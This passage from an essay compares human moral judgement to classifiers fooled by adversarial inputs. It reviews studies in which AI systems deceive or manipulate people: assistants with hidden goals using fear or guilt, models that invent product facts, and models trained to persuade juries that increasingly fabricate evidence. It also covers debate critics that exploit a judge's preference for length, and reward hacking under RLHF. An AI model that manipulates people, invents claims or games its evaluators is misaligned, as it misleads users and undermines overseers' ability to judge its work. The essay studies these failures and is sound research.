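The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures in the top row, but the gap is large either way. The list of tactics had no detectable effect on how often people switched. Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful, though in the purchase scenarios 13% and 29% mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked.

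These effects are far larger than any a faint perturbation has produced, but the setting made them easier to get. The products were fictional and had no brand names, so participants could not look them up or draw on experience. Participants also risked no money. The assistants received each participant's personality scores, and the one with the list of tactics sometimes made up information.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. People discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or read cards that also favoured one side. Everyone could then back their final choice with bonus money they believed was real, by donating it, investing it or giving it up for a trial of the supplement. The researchers gave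 the model the same kind of hidden goal in two conditions. In one they told it to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in the other they told it not to deceive.

Both versions of the model generally changed beliefs about policy and investments more often than the cards did, and both made people more willing to stake their bonus on an investment. On health, however, the version without manipulation instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its responses when the researchers asked for them and in 8.8% when they did not. The two versions did not differ detectably in their effect on policy beliefs, so much of the influence may have come from ordinary one-sided argument.

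### What makes these cases different

An adversarial picture can affect a viewer in a single look. The adversaries in these experiments acted over many turns and changed what people had learned by the time they chose. Whether the choice was a mistake depends on what people had reason to believe.

In the task with the two squares, preferring the target was not obviously wrong. Always choosing the same square would have earned 25 rewards, whichever square it was. Participants had good reason to choose a square that had often given rewards when the other rarely had. They just didn't know that the rewards depended on their own behaviour. Q-learning, a simple rule with no moods or lapses of attention, was at least as easy to steer as people were. Being steerable in this way may come with learning from rewards in general, rather than being a particularly human defect.

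Arguments raise the same difficulty. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons they can weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens their reasoning, but their measure of changed beliefs counts the effects of both. A listener who believes a fact that an assistant invented about a product may also be reasoning well from false information. That is a serious harm, but it differs from a faint pattern making someone see a dog as a cat.

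A closer counterpart to an adversarial example would be a kind of change that reliably moves a person's judgment toward an answer someone else has chosen, without altering anything relevant to the right answer. Of the three tasks in the 2020 study, the one with the common and rare shapes comes closest. Each shape had a definite right response, and the order of the earlier shapes didn't affect it. The adversary still caused extra errors, but only about two in 350 trials.

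A similar test of arguments would keep the facts and reasons the same and change only their order or wording. Researchers could run such a test with moral dilemmas, but they would again face the problem of deciding which answer is right.

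## Whether moral values can have adversarial inputs

The computer engineer Wei Dai argued in 2018 that human values may fail much as image classifiers do. On this view, some situations, descriptions and arguments would make people approve of things they shouldn't, and AI systems could find these inputs by accident or on purpose. Dai returned to the subject in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a 2025 list of problems that need to be better understood.

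### The argument and the perceptual evidence

Dai did not number the steps, but the argument has roughly four premises:

1. People form their values in a narrow range of situations.
2. Outside that range, their verdicts are close to arbitrary.
3. A system that searches for what people approve of will sometimes find those arbitrary verdicts, whether or not anyone intends it to.
4. People can't reliably tell when this has happened, and it is hard to build a system that can tell for them.

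If all four are true, even an AI system that tries to help could lead people to endorse things they have no good reason to want. It might give them new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or offer pleasures they can't resist. Someone might ask it for help with a philosophical question and get an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Other systems might deliberately change people's values to benefit the systems' owners.

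The first premise is plausible, but it implies less than it may seem to, because people also learn to see from a limited range of scenes and still recognise a cat in a line drawing or a photographic negative. One reply to Dai made a similar point about explicit reasoning, which has worked well in surroundings very different from those in which humans evolved.

The second premise is more doubtful. A standard neural network does give arbitrary verdicts outside its range, confidently naming objects in images where people mostly see only static. Another reply suggested that values work like human perception in this respect, so that someone asked to rank two completely alien worlds would be indifferent between them. Dai partly agreed. Perhaps values apply to our mental models of situations, and we can't evaluate a situation that is too strange to model. The dangerous situations would then be those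 that seem familiar enough to judge but differ in a way we have missed.

The premise also concerns situations far from ordinary life. For example, someone could have sensible views about every familiar case but none about minds that can be copied. An adversarial perturbation, however, leaves a photograph close to the original, so its closer moral counterpart is a small change of wording that makes someone judge a familiar case differently. If such a change reliably moves judgments toward a chosen answer while leaving everything relevant the same, we can call it an exploitable direction.

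The perceptual evidence gives the third premise more support. Attacks on people became much stronger when researchers used better stand-ins for human vision. An attack on values might not need a stand-in, because a chatbot could try an argument on thousands of users and record how many agreed. Dai points out that success is easy to measure because the attacker only has to check whether the target now accepts the desired view.

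The comparison with networks is discouraging for the fourth premise. Adversarial training protects a classifier because researchers know the right label for every perturbed picture, but nobody has such labels for values. Dai adds that a defensive system would have to separate manipulation from useful information, and that shutting out all outside influence would also stop people from learning about morality.

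### Moving moral ratings in both directions

A small experiment suggests that a chatbot can change moral judgments in a chosen direction. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. Participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and four with one that kept to non-moral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the person's rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale and for strictness if it was below.

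Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the ratings that the chatbot tried to lower averaged 7.5 before the conversation, 7.0 after it, and 6.8 at the follow-up. The ratings it tried to raise, which came from only 26 people, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the other cases barely changed.

The design makes these figures hard to interpret. Unusually high or low ratings tend to be followed by more moderate ones, even if nothing happens in between. The comparison cases would hide this tendency because they mixed high and low ratings. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out as an explanation. They also conclude that participants did not notice the influence, but their evidence is indirect. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing.

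Even if the chatbot caused the whole change, the experiment can't show that anyone's new rating was worse than the old one, because some participants may have heard a good reason to be more lenient.

### Whether a person's values can be mistaken

The main objection to Dai's argument is that there is no independent standard by which a person's values could be wrong. A classifier that calls a cat a truck is mistaken because the picture shows a cat. But if a person's values are themselves the standard, then any judgement they produce is correct for that person, even a random ranking of two alien worlds.

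According to a related reply, the problem has no solution if people can never recognise their bad verdicts; if they can, their complete values already include the correction, and an AI system that understood those values would be safe. The second conclusion seems too hasty, because a person might act on a bad verdict within a week but take a year to recognise it as bad. Similarly, someone with a ruler can still misjudge the Müller-Lyer lines before measuring them.

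We can call a moral verdict mistaken only by some standard other than the verdict itself, as with judgments about altered photographs. That standard could be what the person would conclude on reflection, consistency across equivalent descriptions, or moral facts, if there are any.

A clinic charges its better-off patients $50 for a visit and its poorer patients $30. One leaflet describes this as a $20 discount for poorer patients on a standard price of $50. Another describes it as a $20 surcharge for better-off patients on a standard price of $30. What each patient pays is the same in both descriptions. Ana approves of the policy after reading the first leaflet, but would have condemned it if she had read the second instead.

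Suppose Ana sees both leaflets, learns the relevant facts and thinks for as long as she wants. If she concludes that people should pay what they can afford, her condemnation was the mistake. If she concludes that the same treatment should cost everyone the same, her approval was. Judging her quick verdicts against her considered one answers the objection without appealing to anything outside her own values.

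It does require that there be a fact about what she would conclude, and there may not be one. If she would approve after starting with the discount leaflet but condemn after starting with the other, reflection leads to two answers. Dai worries that philosophy in general depends on its starting point in this way, because people accept wrong ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. We would also have to say what counts as good reflection without building in the answer we want.

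**Consistency.** The policy is the same in both leaflets, so at least one of Ana's verdicts must be wrong. We don't need a theory of fair prices to conclude this, but we can't say which verdict is wrong, and we must be sure the descriptions are equivalent. "Standard price" might suggest what a visit costs the clinic. A reader of the second leaflet might then infer that better-off patients pay more than their visit costs, which would be a reason to judge the policy differently. Stating the actual cost in both leaflets would remove that difference.

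Consistency also misses some mistakes. A manipulator who got Ana to approve of a cruel policy under every description would leave her perfectly consistent.

If there are moral facts, charging by income is either acceptable or not, whatever Ana thinks. One of her verdicts is then wrong, even if no amount of reflection would reveal it. Checking her verdicts against moral facts is the closest equivalent to measuring the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure, but it requires us to believe that such facts exist. It also helps in practice only if we can discover them, and people who believe in moral facts still disagree about what they are.

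Dai's reply to the objection draws on the first and third standards. Philosophical reasoning might show how to extend the less arbitrary parts of our values to new cases, or whether objective morality exists. Dai also thinks some values are clearly less arbitrary than others. We seem to have more reason to follow a value learned in childhood, or one with a deep justification, than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. A verdict reached by extending our values at random seems more like the value caused by the cosmic ray.

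Consistency is the most useful of the three standards for an experimenter because it can reveal a mistake before anyone settles what the right answer is. It also best fits the idea of an exploitable direction. If relabelling surcharges as discounts reliably wins approval for any pricing policy, a clinic could relabel its surcharges to win approval without giving anyone a reason to approve.

### Telling manipulation from a good argument

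Arguments are harder to assess than leaflets because they usually add something relevant. Suppose Ana changes her mind about the surcharge after someone tells her that the clinic would close without it. She has learned a good reason if the claim is true, and has been deceived if it is false. Her change of mind might be just as large and her reasoning just as careful in both cases, so we can't tell which happened from her response alone.

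A system that learns only from whether it changes minds has the same difficulty. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in criminal cases from London's Old Bailey. Each model had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a juror, played by another language model. Its reward was essentially the rise in the juror's stated probability of guilt.

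When the juror started at 10%, one of these models raised the probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. Invented claims in a typical case rose from about one to more than six. Misrepresenting the evidence and pressuring the juror to change its belief were associated with larger shifts, but so were appeals to logic. The reward did not distinguish between these tactics, so training could strengthen whichever was easiest to learn.

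Some of the inventions may have been accidental, because the models got worse during training at identifying which of their own claims had no basis in the evidence. This is relevant to Dai's point that a search for approval can do harm without any intention to deceive. The finding doesn't show how real jurors would have responded.

Researchers can separate the influence of an argument's style from that of its merits by giving the right and wrong sides the same advantage. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) did this with detective puzzles. Two AI speakers accused different suspects, and 369 people each read one exchange and chose the culprit. In most exchanges, one speaker used a rhetorical tactic: technical-sounding jargon, fallacies, extra length, or placing information so that it would anchor the reader's judgment. The speaker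 using the tactic sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent person.

On average, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the speaker who used them, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. If readers would otherwise have split evenly, about 59% would side with a speaker who used a tactic. The estimates for all four tactics favored the speaker who used them, but none was statistically significant on its own.

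The method resembles that of the picture experiments. The researchers tried the altered speeches on six language models and kept only those that moved at least one model in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The effect then transferred to people. The longer speeches included an additional supporting reason, so this is not a perfect example of an exploitable direction. But the puzzles had known solutions, so we can say that a tactic used for the wrong side pushed people toward a mistake.

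This test needs cases where we know which side is right, and in moral disputes we rarely do. People may instead judge an argument by its source. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) suggests that reasons from an AI influence moral judgments partly because people see the AI as unbiased and purely rational, which is weak evidence that the reasons are good. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai concludes that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which means understanding what makes philosophical reasoning succeed. Dai thinks this could take decades.

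### Whether deliberation protects people

People may not need a general theory of good arguments to resist manipulation, as long as they stop and think. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that the ability to do this makes people much harder to manipulate than current language models. Many attacks on both people and models set one norm against another, such as helping someone and avoiding harm. People can weigh the two norms and decide which matters more in that case.

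Millière uses the philosopher W. D. Ross's distinction between a *prima facie* duty, which counts in favour of an action but can be outweighed, and what you ought to do all things considered. Keeping a promise and preventing a serious accident are both *prima facie* duties. If you can prevent the accident only by breaking the promise, then all things considered you ought to break it. To reach that verdict, you have to notice the conflict and compare the two duties, instead of following whichever one the situation has brought to mind.

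The same process can stop a fraudster. Suppose someone claiming to be a colleague tells an employee that a system has failed, a deadline is an hour away, and they need access to confidential files. The employee's first impulse may be to help, but they can also ask what would happen if the story were false, whether there is a safer way to help, and what the company's policy is for emergencies. Training can make asking these questions a habit.

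Millière accepts that people often fail to think carefully. Time pressure, mental load and distress make them more likely to follow a first impulse, and fraudsters exploit this by inventing emergencies. These failures leave people less protected in practice, but they don't show that careful thought itself is unreliable. They are also fairly easy to guard against, for instance by making people wait before they approve an unusual request.

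An attacker can also supply the arguments people use to deliberate, which is a harder problem. Dai thinks intuition and explicit reasoning provide some protection by checking each other, and that we feel confused when they disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason toward what they already want to believe. People can also be so confident in one that they override the other. A careful reader who finds no flaw in a bad argument may be more convinced of its conclusion than someone who never read it.

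Careful thought protects people less well against an attacker who can search for arguments. Suppose a careful thinker detects 95% of misleading arguments. A single misleading argument chosen at random would probably fail, but a system that could generate 100 and test them on similar people would find about five that tend to work, and could then show the person only those. Careful thought makes the search longer, but it prevents the attack only if no misleading argument would work on the person, or if the ones that work on others fail on them.

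People may also deliberate about the wrong thing without realising it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI-written answers and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as though they had picked it. Participants did not report 91% of these switches. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, saw the other answer instead, and praised it as specific and accurate.

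The failure is easier to understand given that the texts were unfamiliar, little was at stake, and the explanation page did not show the two answers side by side. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switches, and some explanations fitted the answer they had originally picked. Wu cites earlier work in which people noticed switches more often when the choices concerned their own moral attitudes. So while the result doesn't show that people would defend just any moral view, it shows that someone can give sensible-looking reasons for a choice they never made, which is a problem for any standard that relies on people's own account of their reasons.

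### When people judge what AI systems produce

Developers already train AI systems to win human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. If raters' judgment has exploitable weaknesses, this process can find them without anyone looking for them.

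*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, evaluators rated one model's answers more highly even though misleading language became more common in them. More than 80% of the answers received the highest rating, an increase of 48%. In answers about politics, vague wording rose by about 9.8%, and technically true but misleading statements rose by about 4.1%.

The usual measurements may not reveal the problem. Wu trained models to predict people's preferences using data in which some preferences had been deliberately reversed. When half were reversed, the data contained no information about which answers people preferred, and picking a model's highest-scoring answer was no better than picking one at random. Yet the highest score still rose as the number of answers increased, so someone watching only the scores would have seen steady improvement.

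An older proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), tries to help the judge by giving the system an opponent. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most that was true and useful. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point on which the debate ends, without knowing everything about either place.

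In a debate with one statement each, let H(q, x, y) be 1 if the judge sides with Alice after seeing question q, her statement x and Bob's reply y. Alice can guarantee a win if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Longer debates have more alternating choices. Irving and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds and perfect play, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems. Some of these may take an enormous number of steps to solve directly but need only a moderate amount of memory.

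In the proof, we can choose the judge H to suit the problem, but a human judge may not be suitable. The formula requires only a statement that makes H equal 1, which could be a good argument or one that exploits an error in the judge. Bob's reply protects against such an exploit only if it can undo the error. The proposal therefore depends on what Irving and colleagues call its central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

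They treat this claim as something to test. They worry in particular about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They suggest using several judges or training people to judge better. They also ask whether debate could lead people to give up moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with.

Recent tests on factual questions give some reason for optimism. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, though more than two in five individual judges still chose the wrong answer. Talking to a single AI adviser, assigned to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, did not help,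 with accuracy going from 51.3% to 48.8%. When groups of people combined their answers by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, which supports the suggestion of using several judges.

Training systems to win debates is a more demanding test, because they can learn the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge. When the model only had to persuade the judge that its solutions were right, its scores kept rising but its accuracy eventually fell. Adding a critic that argued against each solution largely prevented this. The best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when a program checked the answers.

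This worked only because the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, its criticisms grew longer and longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The critic was meant to expose errors, but it had found its own way to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues think that trained debaters will probably exploit the judge unless such limits stop them, but the limits also prevent some useful explanations.

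The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) describes the underlying problem much as Dai does. Suppose people judge all but a small fraction of questions correctly. That fraction depends on which questions we count. Even if people are wrong about only one ordinary question in 1,000, trained debaters might steer their debates toward those questions, and the judge could then be wrong almost every time.

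The proposed remedy lets Bob choose any fraction ε of the questions and replace the judge's answers to them. Alice can then win only with an argument that still works without those answers. For this to work, the designers need a realistic value of ε, measured over the right set of questions. Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. The reply was that, for some questions, larger teams with more expertise and time can give more accurate answers to compare with. For moral questions, this means relying on the reflection standard again, and we would need a reason to think the same bad arguments had not persuaded the larger team.

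## What experiments on moral judgment show

Decades before anyone altered a photograph to fool a neural network, psychologists were testing whether rewording a moral problem would change people's answers. As with the clinic's two leaflets, someone who gives different verdicts on equivalent descriptions has made a mistake. Some of the effects they found are large and easy to reproduce, but others shrank or disappeared when researchers pooled the data.

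### Lives saved and lives lost

In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. Another group chose between the same two options described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would. Of the people who read about lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths.

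Tversky and Kahneman wrote both versions by hand, and each wording pushes people toward a particular answer. An official who wants support for the certain option can talk about lives saved, and one who prefers the gamble can talk about deaths. If the two descriptions are equivalent, the wording is a good candidate for an exploitable direction.

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments of this kind with 49,564 participants. They measured each effect as

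d = (average answer under one wording − average under the other) / standard deviation of the answers.

When separate groups read the two wordings, the average effect size (d) was 0.50. If opinion would otherwise split evenly, about 60% of people would choose an option under the wording that favours it and about 40% under the other.

Published results probably exaggerate the effect, because striking findings are easier to publish. In these data, small studies reported larger effects than big ones, and suspiciously many results fell right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues corrected for this with a method that adds hypothetical missing studies until the small ones spread evenly around the average. It added 93 studies and reduced d to 0.22, or about 54% against 46%. The correction is rough, since small studies can differ from large ones for other reasons,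 but the 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.28 still excludes zero.

The average mostly reflects the disease problem, since 207 of the 243 effect sizes came from it or close variants. The effect sizes also vary widely around the average. The original gap between 72% and 22%, for example, corresponds to a d of more than 1.

### The order of the cases

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the Switch version, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the Push version, someone can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. People generally judge pushing to be worse, but their judgment of diverting the trolley depends on which version they read first.

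Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of cases like these to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. Some pairs concerned luck, such as two drunk drivers who behave identically, though only one kills somebody. Others compared acts with omissions, such as snatching a life vest from a drowning person and failing to offer one's own. Order effects were about the same size in all three groups. In the life-vest case, 38% of philosophers who read about the act first rated the act and the omission as morally equal, compared with 25% of those who read about the omission first.

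The order of the cases even seemed to affect whether philosophers accepted a general principle. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them, which would explain why pushing is worse than switching. Of the philosophers who read the side-effect cases first, 62% accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read the means cases first.

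Reading the Push case first makes people judge switching more harshly, so a speaker who wanted an audience to condemn switching could open with pushing. But in most experiments, order barely changes how people judge pushing.

Whether people in these experiments judge the two cases equally bad depends on which they read first. The Push case may be relevant because it draws attention to the person who dies, but that alone would not explain the difference, since everyone eventually reads both cases. A likely reason is that people have committed to an answer on the first case and try to keep the second consistent with it.

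### Whether expertise or reflection helps

In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two trolley cases and two problems modelled on the disease problem. The researchers made half of the participants wait 15 seconds after reading each case before answering, and asked them to use the time to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

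| | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers who chose the gamble | 79% ("die") | 32% ("saved") |
| Other academics who chose the gamble | 83% ("die") | 43% ("saved") |
| All participants who rated Push and Switch the same | 24% (Switch first) | 45% (Push first) |
| Ethics specialists who rated their two trolley cases the same | 26% (Switch first) | 56% (Switch second) |

Philosophers were no less susceptible than other academics. The wording may have affected them somewhat less, but the statistical uncertainty is too small for them to have been close to immune. It didn't help to know about framing effects or the trolley problem beforehand, to claim expertise in them, or to have held a settled opinion. Ethics specialists showed a larger order effect than other philosophers, but there were only 99 of them and the difference was not statistically significant.

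The waiting period roughly doubled the time people took and affected their judgments. With the wait, 39% rated the two trolley cases the same, compared with 54% without it. But order and wording influenced their answers as much as they did without the wait. The study could have missed a modest benefit, and thinking alone for 15 seconds is only a mild test of reflection. Participants answered everything in one sitting, so the results don't show whether their judgments would have been the same a week later.

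The earlier finding about principles did not replicate. This time 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second. But only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to those of the 2012 study, too few to rule out the original effect. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, reports that later work did confirm the order effects on philosophers' judgments of particular cases.

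Having just answered a similar problem in the opposite wording did weaken the framing effect. On the first problem, about 80% of participants chose the gamble under "die" and 40% under "saved". Schwitzgebel and Cushman's odds ratios imply figures of roughly 60% and 57% on the second problem. Some people may have noticed that the problems were alike, and others may have repeated their first answer.

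David Mandel objects that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the certain option is better than the gamble in one version and worse in the other, so people who choose differently are reasoning well about different facts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the gap between the two versions would then have been just as wide on the second problem, but it was narrower. That isn't decisive, because the gap would also have narrowed if people had repeated their first answer. Their stronger reply is that experts on the disease problem presumably know the numbers are meant to be exact, yet the wording swayed them as much as anyone.

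Extra information might reduce the effect of wording more than extra thought does. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which students could open cards with further details before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. The wording made a 19-point difference to their decisions when they had opened at most one card, and no clear difference when they had opened more. But the students decided how many cards to open, so those who opened more may have been more careful to begin with. Each topic also appeared with only one wording, so it is hard to separate the effect of the wording from that of the topic.

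### How often the framing changes a verdict

Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, estimated that about 80% of the moral judgments in such experiments would have been the same under the other version. In one experiment, people read about a man who lies to a buyer about a defect in the car he is selling. The buyer is a stranger in one case and a friend in the other. Of the people who read about the stranger first, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton subtracts this 22-point difference from 100% and concludes that 78% of people would have given the same verdict in either order.

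The 80% is an average over 30 statistically significant effects, most of them order effects, with individual figures from 60% to 96%. Demaree-Cotton left out results that showed no reliable effect, which makes moral judgment look less stable than it is. But Demaree-Cotton also left out the disease problem, because it asks people which programme they favour and not which is morally right. McDonald and colleagues count it as a moral judgment. In Tversky and Kahneman's version, the same subtraction would leave only 50% unchanged, which is lower than any figure in the average.

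McDonald and colleagues also object to the subtraction itself, which gives the share of people who would change their verdict only if nobody moves against the trend. Write p and q for the shares of people who agree with a verdict under the two versions. The share whose answer depends on the version is

at least |p − q|, and at most min(p, 1 − q) + min(q, 1 − p).

In the car case, changing the order would change the answers of between 22% and 46% of people. At the upper end, 34 people in 100 would move toward the verdict and 12 away from it, so someone who wanted to steer the group would still gain only 22. This net figure may therefore understate how unreliable people are, but it correctly measures how far the change moves a group toward a chosen answer.

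To narrow the range, researchers have to show the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Even this design has limits, because people may remember and repeat their first answer, and some would change their answer even if the two questions were identical.

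A change in wording can also push different audiences in opposite directions. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) used a story in which someone can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. When the story was about "you", 19% of non-philosophers said there was an obligation to shoot, compared with 53% when it was about "Jim". Among philosophers, the figures were 36% for "you" and 9% for "Jim". A manipulator would need to know the audience before choosing the pronoun. Demaree-Cotton doubts that this change is irrelevant, because readers know far more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's.

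*Reliable but not home free?* (2016) points out that a frame might change how strongly someone holds a verdict without changing the verdict itself. Counting changed verdicts would miss this shift, which could still matter when the person weighs the verdict against other considerations. Some moral opinions seem to resist framing. *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?* (Andow 2018) asked whether certain features of a case matter morally, instead of asking for a verdict on the case, and found no framing effect. Demaree-Cotton expects framing to have less influence on everyday moral questions about which people hold firm views, but most experiments use strange dilemmas and so cannot confirm this.

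### Disgust

Other experiments kept the moral problem the same and changed how the person judging it felt. Researchers exposed people to a foul smell, a bitter drink or a revolting picture, then asked how wrong various acts were. Several well-known studies found that disgust made people's judgments harsher. If so, someone could have some influence over a verdict by controlling the smell of the courtroom.

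*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) covers 51 experiments, 20 of them unpublished, with 5,102 participants in total. Across the 50 that tested whether disgust makes condemnation harsher, the average d was 0.11, so disgust explained well under 1% of the variation in people's judgments. The average was 0.17 in the published studies and 0.03 in the unpublished ones. When Landy and Goodwin corrected the published results the way McDonald and colleagues did for framing, the estimate fell to −0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.10.

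Disgust may still have some effect on moral judgment. Disgusting tastes and smells had larger effects than pictures, and imagining something disgusting had essentially none. Disgust also made people somewhat more critical of acts that are not normally moral matters (d = 0.21), but only 13 studies tested this, and the published ones again showed larger effects than the unpublished ones. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* later reported two large studies, with 1,412 people between them, in which disgust did not directly make judgments more severe.

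Even if the effect were real, disgust would be a crude way to influence moral judgment, because it could only push people toward condemnation. Researchers had picked it by hand, guided by theories of emotion. The average effect is so close to zero that there is little point in asking whether it survives reflection. This is also a reason for caution about any striking result on moral judgment that rests on a few small experiments. Unlike the disgust effect, the effect of gain and loss wording shrank under the same correction but did not disappear.

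### Defending an answer one did not give

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a magic trick to reverse people's stated moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the others rated current issues, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

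Some of the statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and uncovered statements that meant the opposite. Someone who had agreed that the surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

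Participants noticed a little under half of the reversals, even counting the ones they said only afterwards had felt wrong, and 69% of participants missed at least one. In addition, 53% argued unambiguously against their own original position at least once, based on ratings of their transcribed explanations by three people who didn't know the original answers.

Weak opinions only partly explain why people missed the reversals. People noticed reversals more often when they had given a strong rating, but they still missed 31% of them when the original rating was at either end of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than others. Politically active participants did notice more reversals when the statements concerned current issues.

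The experimenter chooses which view each person ends up defending, so the effect is more than random inconsistency. But it works quite differently from framing, because the reversed statement has a different meaning and false evidence about their own past answer misleads people. A person who sees their own rating next to a statement has a fairly good reason to think they agreed with it. Some may also have found it awkward to object when the experimenter summed up the altered answer and asked them to confirm it, although Hall and colleagues tried to make corrections easy and said they would not judge anyone's opinions.

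Having to give reasons evidently did not protect people from the trick, since many of them argued well for the side opposite their original view. Nobody knows how long the new opinions would have lasted, because the researchers revealed the trick at the end of the session. They had adapted the method from stage magic rather than finding it by a search.

### Whether anyone has searched for moral wordings

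Researchers have trained an adversary on a model of people's choices and used it to steer participants in simple games. No published study appears to have done the same for moral verdicts, which would mean searching for wordings that push people toward a chosen answer without changing the facts, then testing those wordings on people. Studies from 2025 and 2026 come close, but each lacks at least one of these elements.

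Two of the closest studies tested language models instead of people. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) systematically varied how a moral conflict was narrated and how the question was asked, while keeping the conflict the same. Four models mostly kept their verdicts when only surface details changed, but changing the point of view often altered who they blamed. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added emotional material irrelevant to the case. This shifted models' judgments by more than 30%, even in some cases with a fairly clear answer. The idea came from experiments on people, including studies of smells and background noise, but the disgust results are a reason not to assume that people would show the same effect.

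*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for framings that lead to an outcome the speaker prefers. It treats a framing as something that changes what a listener believes before any evidence arrives, and uses a language model to propose framings and improve them step by step. Language models also take the place of human listeners, so the study cannot show whether the optimised framings would work on people. It concerns persuasion in general, not moral verdicts.

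*When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?* comes closest to the method of the picture experiments. The researchers trained small language models to imitate individual people's answers to moral dilemmas, then showed human participants the dilemmas on which the models disagreed most. This resembles the search for digit-like images that two people would read differently. But the method selects dilemmas that divide opinion, so it succeeds when participants disagree more, not when more of them give a chosen answer. The dilemmas also differ in their facts.

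*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) includes a survey of 20 people, who chose between following and breaking a rule in ambiguous scenarios. The researchers added three kinds of context, and each made people more willing to break the rule. They asked for immediate intuitions, so the result doesn't show what people would say after thinking. The added context may also have given people new reasons, in which case changing their minds would not be a mistake.

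### How moral and perceptual effects compare

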